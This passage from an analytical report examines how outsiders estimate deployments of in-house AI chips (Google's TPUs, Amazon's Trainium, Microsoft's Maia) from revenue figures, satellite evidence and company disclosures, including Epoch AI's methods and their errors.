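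The six programs came from Google's own services and included part of Google Translate; RankBrain, which helps rank search results; and AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at Go. In July 2016, multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, accounted for 61 per cent of the work on deployed TPUs. Networks for sequences such as speech and text accounted for 29 per cent, and convolutional networks, used mainly for images, for 5 per cent. Chip designers outside Google could not see this mix, and all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading computer architecture conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks.

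Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Nvidia's K80 GPU and an Intel Haswell processor, which Google ran in the same datacenters. Averaged over the actual mix of work, a TPU was 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two dies and 29 times as fast as a Haswell. Compared with the K80 die, the TPU ranged from no faster on one network of a type used for translation to 60 times as fast on one perceptron.

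Much of the gain came from a limit on response time. Google's users were waiting for replies, so developers of one program required 99 per cent of answers within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the TPU delivered 225,000 answers a second and the K80 GPU about 13,500, a ratio of nearly 17. The K80's hardware suited bulk work. With larger batches and slower answers, it could have reached 36,500 answers a second and the TPU 280,000, a ratio of under eight.

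The abstract reports that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. That range includes the comparison with the Intel processor and leaves out the power used by the host server, the ordinary computer that sends the TPU its work. With host servers included, a TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server. Google's engineers were measuring Google's chip against 2015 hardware, so the ratios are of historical interest only. The paper uses power as a stand-in for cost because Google would not publish prices "or data that might let them be deduced".

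### How the chip stayed out of sight

The TPU was easy to hide because it changed little about the datacenter. Its card fitted into the disk slot of an existing server, and four cards added less than 20 per cent to the server's power use when running an image network. Google needed no new kind of building, and its users got the same search results and translations slightly faster.

At 10 per cent of full load, a TPU still drew 88 per cent of its full-load power, because the short schedule had left no time for energy-saving features. Even an outsider who could measure a rack's power consumption would have struggled to tell a busy TPU from a nearly idle one.

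Outsiders learned of the chip because Google chose to announce it, and the announcement revealed little. When the paper appeared, AIwire (2017) noted that Google had said hardly anything about the hardware until then. A later article about the same chip, *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, credits it with serving more than a billion people. The first TPU had therefore reached stage six of the deployment ladder, serving real requests, while the public knew nothing about stage one.

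It is unclear whether the evidence also covers stage seven, a known share of Google's inference. The abstract describes the six programs as representing 95 per cent of neural-network inference demand in Google's datacenters, but elsewhere the paper describes them as 95 per cent of TPU use. Neither figure is the share of Google's inference that ran on TPUs, because some of the same programs could also have been running on ordinary processors.

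The case shows that a large company can use an in-house chip across major services without outsiders noticing, so the lack of an announcement is poor evidence that no chip exists. Google could hardly do this unnoticed at its current volume, because it spends more than $10 billion a year on TPUs and a publicly traded supplier has to report where its growth comes from.

### The TPU by December 2026

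Google has since released a new generation every year or two, and has usually made a cheaper chip alongside a larger one. The prices below are Epoch AI's median estimates of what Google pays Broadcom.

| Chip | First public availability | Purpose, as Epoch AI classifies it | Price to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i | early 2020 | inference only | $2,300 |
| TPU v4 | May 2022 | general, grouped with the inference chips | $3,400 |
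| TPU v5e | August 2023 | low-cost inference | $2,700 |
| TPU v5p | December 2023 | training | $6,000 |
| TPU v6e | October 2024 | low-cost, grouped with the inference chips | $4,100 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | grouped with the training chips | $12,000 |

The eighth generation began with the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *Google expands TPU lineup to four chips for AI agents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google announced two more on 9 November 2026. The 8i Max, meant for very long prompts, joins two 8i chips in one package, so counting packages would give half as many chips for the same silicon. The 8tx is for confidential inference, even though its name resembles the training chip's. Rojas counts all four as shipped in 2026, but a November announcement is weak evidence that the last two had reached any users.

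Google used to offer TPUs only through its own cloud. It began delivering them directly to customers' datacenters in 2025, according to 金融界's *谷歌AI基础设施首席技术官否认对外出售TPU是落后原因，称将签更多这类分销合作* (2026). Google first earned revenue from selling the hardware in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hart's *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (2026).

*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, November 2026) listed Anthropic, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI as TPU customers, but the four are at very different stages of the deployment ladder. The evidence of use is strongest for Meta. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* cited Google's developer blog in reporting that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta. The software for this is TorchTPU, which *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes as an open-source collaboration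 between the two companies. This evidence puts Meta's TPUs at stage six, though the Tom's Hardware article gives no chip count.

OpenAI said only in late October that it planned to buy TPUs, and the link Shan and colleagues give for this leads to a job advertisement for a TPU software engineer. Oracle will rent TPUs to its own cloud customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are tied to TPUs, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing. That is over 30 times what Google spent on TPUs in 2025, but these are promises to pay in future years, and many of the chips do not exist yet.

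Google's own statements describe its TPU sales in words and ratios. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, cited more than 100 significant TPU customers on the October earnings call. Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth in a quarter when cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, but gave no dollar figure for them. A month earlier, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026), he told investors that Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest rival's among the large cloud companies. Without the rival's figure, that ratio can't be converted into a number of chips either.

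### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's estimate fills this gap with a chain of multiplications and one division:

chips = (Broadcom's AI revenue × share from accelerators × Google's share) ÷ average price

The estimate starts from its firmest figure, the AI chip revenue that Broadcom reports every quarter. This revenue totaled $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024 and almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025. Broadcom's 2025 fiscal year ended on 2 November, so Epoch AI interpolates the figures to fit calendar quarters.

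This revenue also includes networking chips, which carry data between accelerators. Broadcom's managers have said on earnings calls that accelerators make up 65 to 70 per cent of the total. At 65 per cent, accelerators brought in $13 billion in 2025.

Broadcom does not disclose how much of that came from Google. For 2024, Epoch AI subtracted the roughly $987 million that Meta, the other main customer, reported spending with Broadcom, which left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, it used rougher evidence. If Google's TPU spending grew as fast as its total capital spending, which rose by about 75 per cent, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Outside estimates that Google accounted for about 90 per cent of Broadcom's accelerator revenue give $11.7 billion, and other analysts' models range from $11 billion to $13 billion. If accelerator revenue was $13 billion, the top of these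 ranges is too high, because it would leave nothing for Meta.

Epoch AI next estimates the price of a chip in each generation. It adds up the cost of the processor die, the memory, the packaging, and the remaining parts and testing. The cost of a die depends on TSMC's price for a wafer, how many dies fit on it and the fraction that work. Epoch AI then divides the total cost by one minus Broadcom's margin, which it takes to be about 60 per cent, to get the price in the table above.

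Finally, Epoch AI's model averages these prices over the mix of generations in production, which matters because an Ironwood costs Google almost three times as much as a v6e. The model assumes that Google switches production quickly from one low-cost chip to the next while making the larger chips in parallel. For 2025, it assumes Google made the v6e and v5p all year and Ironwood from the second half. Broadcom doesn't publish the mix, so Epoch AI based each generation's share largely on conversations with TPU experts.

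For 2025, the table uses $20 billion × 65% × 90% = $11.7 billion. The three mixes are illustrations chosen to give round average prices. The last column converts the chips into H100-equivalents by published peak speed, counting each v6e as 0.93 of an H100, each v5p as 0.46 and each Ironwood as 2.3.

| Share of chips: v6e / v5p / Ironwood | Average price | Chips bought for $11.7 billion | H100-equivalents |
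|---|---|---|---|
| 65% / 30% / 5% | about $5,000 | 2.3 million | 2.0 million |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | about $6,000 | 2.0 million | 2.2 million |
| 40% / 15% / 45% | about $8,000 | 1.5 million | 2.2 million |

Ironwood was still a minority of production in the third quarter of 2025, with the main increase to follow in 2026, so the first two rows are more plausible. Across the rows, the number of chips varies by more than half but their total computing power by only about a tenth, because an Ironwood costs about three times as much as a v6e and does two and a half times the arithmetic. An outsider who misjudges the mix can therefore get the number of TPUs badly wrong but their computing power nearly right.

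### How wide the uncertainty is

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to find out how the errors combine. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median result, and the interval spans the central 90 per cent of results.

The error in the chip count can be estimated roughly by hand. Suppose that Google's spending was between $11 billion and $13 billion, that each chip's price is uncertain by the same proportion as Epoch AI's range for Ironwood ($9,800 to $14,700), and that the mix of chips could move the average price between $5,000 and $8,000. If all three errors pointed the same way, the count would be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and 90 per cent of results would fall within a factor of about 1.4 of the middle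 estimate. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the price and the mix, and little from Google's spending, although spending seems the most secret of the three.

Epoch AI says most of its published 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction. An interval that wide around the middle row of the table would run from 1.3 million to 2.9 million chips. This range is based on the worked example and its assumed mix, not on Epoch AI's own count.

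TPUs are also only part of Google's computing power. Epoch AI attributes about 9 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 datacenter revenue to Google in its separate estimates of who owns AI chips. That comes to some $18 billion, more than Google paid for TPU modules, although only the Nvidia figure includes networking equipment. At a full-rack price of about $45,000 per GPU, $18 billion would buy 400,000 Blackwell GPUs, or around a million H100-equivalents. On these rough figures, Google got two-thirds of its new computing power in 2025 from TPUs and one-third from Nvidia. Some of the GPUs serve cloud customers who want Nvidia's software, and one analyst cited by Epoch AI thinks a shortage of TPUs forced Google to buy GPUs.

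### Shipped is not the same as running

Broadcom earns its revenue when it sells a chip, so the method measures production and delivery, stages three and four of the ladder. In September 2026, analysts asked why Broadcom's forecast was so cautious. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, answered that the company could ship significantly more chips, but he wondered whether they were "going to be deployed on a timely basis" (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

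Electrical power is the likely bottleneck. In an interview on 1 December 2026, Amin Vahdat, Google's head of AI infrastructure technology, said the company has to predict its needs two, three or even four years ahead and is trying to shorten the wait for power, according to 金融界. Google may well receive chips before it has the power to run them.

When production grows faster, a delay in installing chips leaves a larger share of them idle. Broadcom's AI revenue rose by 64 per cent between its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, or about 13 per cent a quarter. If shipments grew steadily at that rate, the latest quarter's chips would make up about 12 per cent of all those ever shipped, and a three-month delay in installing them would leave that share idle. In the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, AI revenue grew by 54 per cent over the previous quarter, to $16.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom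 Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). If shipments kept growing at that rate, the same delay would leave about 35 per cent idle.

### When Broadcom's customers and Google's partners multiply

Estimating TPU counts from Broadcom's revenue worked well for 2025 because Google bought most of the accelerators Broadcom sold and got nearly all its TPUs from Broadcom. Both conditions are now becoming less true.

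An error in Google's share was tolerable in 2025. If the share was 80 per cent instead of 90, Google spent $1.3 billion less and bought about 220,000 fewer chips at $6,000 each, which is well inside the interval. But the bank HSBC forecast that Google's share would fall to 78 per cent in 2026 as Broadcom's other customers grew, and outsiders cannot check that figure. The same percentage error would also now involve more money. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) gives Broadcom's forecast for the following quarter as $21.7 billion, more than the company earned from AI chips in its entire 2025 fiscal year.

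Direct sales cause a larger error. Broadcom is to sell Anthropic 400,000 TPUs in finished racks for about $10 billion. Anyone who divided $10 billion by Ironwood's usual price of $12,000 would count more than 830,000 chips, about twice the real number, and would credit them to Google, which doesn't own them. The same problem affects the August 2026 quarter. If accelerators were still 65 per cent of the $16.7 billion and Google's share was 78 per cent, TPUs brought in about $8.5 billion. That is about 700,000 chips if Broadcom sold them all as modules at $12,000, or 340,000 if it sold them all in racks at $25,000. Broadcom hasn't published the proportion sold in racks or the price of the eighth generation, and the real figure depends on both.

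An estimate based on Broadcom's revenue misses the TPUs that Google buys through newer design partners. MediaTek already works on the eighth generation. Hart reports a co-design agreement with Marvell in August 2026, linked to a stock warrant worth up to $12.2 billion. That sum is the price of the shares covered by the warrant, so it can't be added to Broadcom's revenue as if it were chip sales. An analyst would need to estimate each partner's TPU revenue separately, with a different margin for each.

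Epoch AI still assigns every TPU to Google, and says it will revisit this as outside sales grow. The assumption probably caused little error until mid-2026. On Google's July earnings call, summarised in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, managers expected only a small part of the revenue from TPU sales to come in 2026 and much more in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes a similar forecast from Morgan Stanley, in which sales of TPU systems rise from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028. Vahdat expects Google to sign more distribution partners after Oracle and Crux AI, a company backed by the investment firm Blackstone. By 2027, the number of TPUs made will probably be much larger than the number Google owns, so researchers will have to state which of the two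 they are estimating.

### Training or inference

Even a perfect count of TPUs would not show how many run inference. The first TPU could only run inference, but most of its successors can also train models. Epoch AI groups Ironwood with the training chips because of its size and memory, yet outside testers have measured it serving language models at a lower cost than Nvidia's B200. The owner can also switch a chip between training and inference overnight, without any change in suppliers' orders.

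The split between the 8t and the 8i doesn't solve this, because Broadcom doesn't report revenue by product and a chip designed for inference can still do part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model learns from huge numbers of answers it generates, and generating answers is what the 8i does best.

Google's managers have given only an order of priority. On the July call, they put frontier AI development first and said they would balance other internal and outside demand after that. Frontier development includes training, experiments and test runs of new models, so TPUs assigned to it may be fully busy without serving customers. To separate the two uses, outsiders would need an up-to-date version of the July 2016 table that shows the share of deployed TPUs on each kind of work and includes a line for training, and only Google has the records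 to make one.

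## Amazon's Trainium: estimates tested against a company figure

In early January 2026, Epoch AI used evidence about datacenters to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. Google has never published a count of its TPUs, so nobody outside the company can check an estimate of how many it has.

### A training chip that does inference

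Amazon rents out two lines of AI chip through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Inferentia, available since 2019, was designed for inference, and Trainium, available since 2022, was designed for training. Trainium is now used for both. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon (2026) reported that Trainium2 ran most of the inference on Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies send prompts to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and others. Anthropic was also using Trainium2 to train its Claude models.

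Training chips already have the fast memory needed to serve a large language model, and the fast links needed to run models too big for one chip. Using one design for both jobs also lets Amazon spread the development cost over more chips and move them from training to serving as demand changes. Demand has shifted toward serving. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the October 2026 earnings call that inference brought in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue.

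The older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips now matter little, although estimates of their number differ by a factor of five. Epoch AI derives a figure of about 200,000 for 2024 from one research firm's chart and about a million from another firm's total. Each chip has only about 30 per cent of a Trainium2's rated computing power, so even a million would provide no more than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own AI chips.

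In December 2026 Amazon returned to making an inference-only chip. Its Trainium3SR system splits each request between two chips (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). An ordinary Trainium3 handles prefill, and a new chip that keeps the model in SRAM handles decode. Amazon's new open model, Ergo, produces about 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the two chips together.

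*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token. At one byte per weight and one token at a time, generating 2,200 tokens a second requires reading 121,000 gigabytes a second, as much as 16 of Google's Ironwood chips can read from their memory. The system is in limited preview, so few customers can use it yet. If its use spreads, a count of "Trainium chips" will have to specify whether it includes the SRAM chips.

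### What renting a chip proves

AWS customers can rent an instance, which is a server or part of one, with a named type of Trainium chip inside. They get each new chip "by simply launching an instance" (Amazon, 2026). A renter can load a model, time its answers and compare the results with the published specifications. Google kept its first TPU secret for a year, which a company can't do with a chip it rents to the public.

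Renting Trainium has also become easier. *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026) describes TorchNeuron, software that runs existing PyTorch programs on Trainium after one configuration change. Xie and colleagues later reported that Trainium3 delivered more inference per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Such outside tests show that at least some Trainium3 chips are running and that they work well.

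Renting Trainium chips doesn't show how many exist, because a renter sees only the chips that AWS assigns. Someone who tries to rent a thousand learns only whether a thousand are free. In February 2026 Amazon described Trainium2 as fully subscribed, but a customer who failed to get one then could not have told whether Amazon owned 1.4 million or 2.5 million. Bedrock customers see even less, because AWS chooses which chip runs the model they select.

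### From a satellite image to a chip count

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat. An analyst can therefore estimate how much power a large datacenter's servers draw by counting the cooling units in a satellite image, subtracting the spares, and multiplying by the heat each unit can remove. The analyst can check this estimate against permits, because an American datacenter usually needs an air-quality permit for its backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Utility filings and the size of the substation show how much power the site could receive. Satellite images from different months show when each building got its roof and cooling equipment.

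The chip count is then:

chips = (power for servers × share used by AI servers) ÷ power per chip

The power per chip has to include each chip's share of the host processors, fans and network. In an invented example, an analyst counts 250 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and assumes that a fifth are spare. That leaves 400 megawatts. If AI servers use 90 per cent of it and each chip accounts for 0.8 kilowatts, the site holds 450,000 chips. Errors in these inputs can compound. With 30 per cent of the units spare, 80 per cent of the power for AI servers and 1 kilowatt per chip, the estimate falls to 280,000. With 10 per cent spare, 95 per cent for AI servers and 0.7 kilowatts per chip, it rises to about 610,000.

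Other errors are harder to put a range on. The cooling plant shows how much hardware a building can hold, but the racks may take many months to fill. A building that cools its servers mostly with outside air has less cooling equipment to count. Generators and grid connections are sized for the finished site, so they can greatly overstate its present load.

An analyst who sees a new Amazon datacenter can't assume that it is full of Trainium, because Amazon probably got more new computing power from Nvidia in 2025 than from its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon accounted for the same share of Nvidia's datacenter revenue that year as Google, enough for around a million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's revised timeline, Amazon received 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, or about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

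### Epoch AI's model

Most of the datacenter evidence came from Project Rainier, a group of sites that Amazon built for Anthropic. In October 2025 Jassy called it "specific for Anthropic", according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. Epoch AI tracked two of the sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. It combined satellite images with Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips were online at each.

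Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 500,000 to a million. Both ends of that interval came from Amazon's statements, which confirmed nearly 500,000 chips by October and gave a target of a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimate for Madison was about 320,000, with a proportionally wider interval of 190,000 to 540,000. Epoch AI thought Madison probably used Trainium2, but Amazon had not officially confirmed it.

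Epoch AI needed two more numbers to extend its estimate from two sites to Amazon's whole fleet. One was Project Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before the two sites opened, was about 15 per cent of its year-end capacity. Epoch AI therefore capped Rainier's share at 85 per cent and used a range of 70 to 85 per cent.

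The other was Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI roughly guessed was 60 to 90 per cent. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed far more chips than Amazon's own services. Amazon had also reported that Trainium2 revenue grew by 150 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, just as Rainier was starting up. This means that 60 per cent of that quarter's revenue was new.

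With the midpoints of both ranges, about 78 and 75 per cent, the calculation is:

(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ (0.78 × 0.75) ≈ 1.8 million chips

After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI published a version of its simulation to show what the datacenter evidence implied. It gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The January estimate of 2.5 million drew on the same evidence but is near the top of that interval, while Amazon's figure is near the bottom.

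### What "landed" could mean

Amazon said in its February release that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". On the earnings call, Jassy said "over 1.4 million", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. So the figure is a minimum, but Epoch AI reasons that Amazon would have rounded up to 1.5 million if it had got that far.

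A "landed" chip could be one that has arrived or one that is running. Epoch AI leans slightly towards running, because full subscription suggests that customers are using the chips. But customers can also subscribe to capacity that Amazon has yet to switch on. In the same release, Amazon calls Project Rainier the world's largest "operational" cluster, but it doesn't use that clearer word for the 1.4 million chips. In December 2026 the head of AWS, Matt Garman, said Trainium4 servers would "start landing in production" in the second half of 2027, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. He probably wouldn't have needed to add "in production" if landing already meant running. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 highlights accelerating AWS infrastructure spending* replaced "landed" with "deployed", which removes the ambiguity without adding evidence.

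High demand doesn't prove that the chips are in use either. According to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Jassy said in July 2026 that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year and that he expected the same in 2027. A company in that position has a strong reason to switch its chips on quickly. But Microsoft was also short of capacity when Nadella complained of chips that he couldn't plug in.

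The date of Amazon's figure adds a smaller uncertainty, because the figure seems to describe 5 February, five weeks after the end of the year that Epoch AI was estimating. As a count of chips delivered by 31 December, 1.4 million would be too high if it includes January's deliveries and too low if it leaves out chips still waiting for power. Epoch AI allows about 10 per cent for both problems together. The January estimate doesn't fit Amazon's figure under any reading of "landed", since Amazon would have needed another 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that it had received but not installed. On 23 March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million, and it now relies mainly on Amazon's statement.

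### Which assumption failed

If the two sites held 1,034,000 chips, they had 74 per cent of Amazon's 1.4 million. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges imply 58 per cent, and the January estimate implies 41 per cent if it used similar site counts. The January share was too low even on the evidence available at the time, which suggested that Rainier held most of the fleet. The largest error in January was therefore in scaling up from the two sites to all of Amazon.

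The later version gives 1.8 million, and the source of its error is less clear. The table shows how much each input would have to change on its own to lower the total to 1.4 million.

| Input | Midpoint or central value | Epoch AI's 90% range | Value needed for 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the two sites | 1.03 million | 0.69–1.54 million (sum of the two sites' ranges) | 0.81 million |
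| Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | 78% | 70–85% | 98% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | 75% | 60–90% | 95% |

Neither Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips nor Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 could account for the whole error while staying within its range. Together they could, if the first were about 85 per cent and the second about 87 per cent. An error of about 27 per cent in the site count, which is small for this kind of estimate, would also be enough on its own.

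Epoch AI's revised timeline gives a reason to doubt its count of chips at the Rainier sites. The timeline estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, or 750,000 by mid-2025. Epoch AI's datacenter model also puts 750,000 chips online at the two Rainier sites by then. The two estimates can't both be right, because they would leave no chips for Bedrock, Alexa or the capacity Anthropic had before Rainier opened. Amazon's February release also put Project Rainier at "500,000+" chips, hardly more than the number it had confirmed in October. That figure is a minimum and may have been out of date, but it fits a smaller count better.

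A later statement from Amazon supports the same conclusion. Amazon said in December 2026 that Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the total was still about 1.4 million, Anthropic's share was at least 71 per cent, close to Epoch AI's guess of 75 per cent. If Rainier held 78 per cent of just over a million chips, it held about 800,000, close to the number in the first row of the table. This evidence is not conclusive, because "more than a million" could also mean 1.2 million and Amazon may have received more Trainium2 chips during 2026. Epoch AI most likely counted too many chips at the two sites and, in January, also assumed too many elsewhere.

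Packaging forecasts would have given a much more accurate estimate. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 chips in 2024. The total of about 1.38 million is almost exactly Amazon's figure. Some of this must be luck, because the forecast was a year old and chips are packaged some time before they are delivered. But chips like Trainium2 pass through a few packaging lines before going to many datacenters, so a packaging estimate covers the whole fleet, while Epoch AI could see only two sites and had to guess the rest.

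### What Amazon has disclosed since

Amazon has not given a comparable figure for Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. In February 2026 it said only that the chip was "delivering production workloads" and that customers would commit to nearly all of the supply by the middle of the year. A chip running production workloads is at stage six of the deployment ladder. The best public number was Morgan Stanley's old forecast of 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025, but Epoch AI thought it too uncertain to use and left Trainium3 out of its Trainium total.

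The revenue figures have grown quickly but cover more than AI chips. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed revenue from its datacenter chips for the first time, giving an annual rate of more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor (GeekWire, *AWS growth hits 3-year high*). By the second quarter the rate had passed $25 billion (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). The later figure also includes Nitro, the chip that handles networking and security in AWS servers, so the two can't be compared directly. Meta, for example, rents tens of millions of Graviton cores, and its payments for them count toward the total even though they aren't for Trainium. Without a breakdown by chip, the revenue can't be converted into a number of accelerators, as Broadcom's revenue can for the TPU.

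Jassy gave a more useful number on the October call, when he said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day and 2.25 million a year. "Installing" is clearer than "landed", but he didn't say how many were Amazon's own. Garman said in December that AWS planned to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. If that means a million a year, and if the October rate holds, about 1.25 million accelerators a year would come from elsewhere, presumably most of them Trainium. This is a loose estimate, because the two statements cover different periods and Nvidia sometimes counts two GPUs per package. It still suggests that Amazon was installing its own chips at least as fast as in 2025, when it received about 1.1 million, and the newer ones are more powerful.

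Amazon's statements about Bedrock come closest to stage seven, a known share of the owner's inference. Trainium2 ran the majority of Bedrock's inference in February 2026, and in December the company said that Trainium carried most of the service's traffic. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that the number of tokens Bedrock handled had risen nearly 17-fold in a year. If "most" refers to tokens, Trainium's token volume must have grown at least eightfold, even if it had handled every token a year earlier. Amazon can't have increased its number of chips nearly that much, so each chip was probably producing far more tokens, or Amazon had moved many chips to Bedrock from other work.

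"Most" could mean 51 per cent or 95 per cent. Amazon hasn't specified whether it is counting tokens, requests or computing time, and it hasn't let anyone outside the company audit the figure. Bedrock also handles only part of AWS's inference, since its traffic excludes customers who rent GPUs and run their own models. The share could fall because Bedrock now offers several of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's commitment to use Trainium doesn't start until 2027.

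Anthropic is by far the largest confirmed user among the customers Amazon has named. OpenAI's two-gigawatt commitment is not yet evidence of chips in use. Two smaller companies already use Trainium3, according to 金融界. Runway trained a robot-control model on it, and Odyssey runs a model that simulates environments, reaching more than 85 per cent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed on some tasks. Amazon also counts nearly 80 of the 100 largest American companies as Trainium users because they use Bedrock, though many may not know which chip runs their prompts.

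So far Amazon has owned the Trainium chips that its customers use, so its own count covers the whole fleet. That will change if it sells the chips. Jassy said in October that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Chips in other companies' datacenters would count towards production but not towards Amazon's own capacity, a complication that now affects estimates of Google's TPUs.

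## Microsoft's Maia and Tesla's Dojo: announcement and actual use

Microsoft has announced three generations of its Maia accelerator but has not published how many chips it has made. As of August 2026, only Microsoft used Maia, so outsiders could not rent the chip by name and time it themselves, as Amazon's customers can with Trainium. They depend on Microsoft's announcements and on employees who talk to reporters, and these sources give different impressions of the first chip.

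### Maia 100

Microsoft unveiled Maia 100 in November 2023, together with Cobalt 100, a general-purpose processor. It wrote that both chips would "start to roll out early next year" to its datacenters, at first for services such as its AI assistant Copilot and Azure OpenAI Service, through which cloud customers use OpenAI's models. A Microsoft manager quoted in Thurrott's *Ignite 2023* (2023) said Maia was "designed to run" training and inference for OpenAI's models, the search engine Bing, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and ChatGPT.

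Microsoft was vaguer about what it had installed. When a reporter asked how many chips there would be, a spokesperson said only that the company was in the "first phases of deployment" with "initial servers" online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Reveals Custom 128-Core Arm Datacenter CPU, Massive Maia 100 GPU*. Those servers may all have been Cobalt machines. The photographs Microsoft published with the announcement show the Cobalt servers in a datacenter in Quincy, Washington, but the Maia rack in a test chamber at a laboratory in Redmond.

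In June 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft was still only testing Maia 100 internally and did not use it for ChatGPT or Copilot. The Decoder, summarizing that report, adds that the chip dated from 2019 and was designed for image processing rather than generative AI. That would explain why Microsoft had little use for it by the time it was ready.

Microsoft did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, which dealt mainly with the next chip. The claim about Maia 100 comes from unnamed sources, but Microsoft's wording is compatible with it. In a later technical post, Microsoft wrote that its experience running Copilot had informed the chip's design, which does not mean that Copilot ran on the chip. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, by two Microsoft engineering managers (Dighe and Levin, 2026), calls the second generation Microsoft's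 first platform "optimized specifically for AI inference". Maia 100 may have reached stage five of the deployment ladder, installed and powered, in small numbers, but there is no good evidence that it served real requests at scale.

### Why Maia 200 was late

The same report in The Information, citing three people involved, said the next chip was at least six months behind schedule. Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) said that mass production of the chip, code-named Braga, would move from 2025 to 2026 and that the chip would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. The reasons given were too few staff, high turnover and unexpected design changes, some of which were features OpenAI had asked for. In August 2026 The Information's *Microsoft’s Homegrown AI Chip Effort Shows Signs of Life After Slow Start* also attributed the delay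 to early tests that missed internal goals.

These explanations are compatible, but they all come from one outlet's sources, so the many articles that repeat them don't confirm them. Microsoft presented the chip as Maia 200 on 26 January 2026, which does fit the explanations.

At the launch, Microsoft said it had gone from first silicon to the first datacenter rack in less than half the time of comparable programmes (*Maia 200*, 2026). This claim and the reported delay can both be true, because Microsoft's comparison starts when the first chips come back from the foundry and leaves out any months lost to redesign before then.

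### The specifications and the 30 per cent claim

Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which it reads at 7,000 gigabytes a second, and 272 megabytes of SRAM on the processor. Its peak speed is just over 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or twice that with 4-bit numbers. Its power limit is 750 watts. It has an eighth more memory than Google's Ironwood but reads it about 5 per cent more slowly. At that reading speed, a 70-billion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would give a single user at most 100 tokens a second, compared with 105 on Ironwood. One Maia 200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed.

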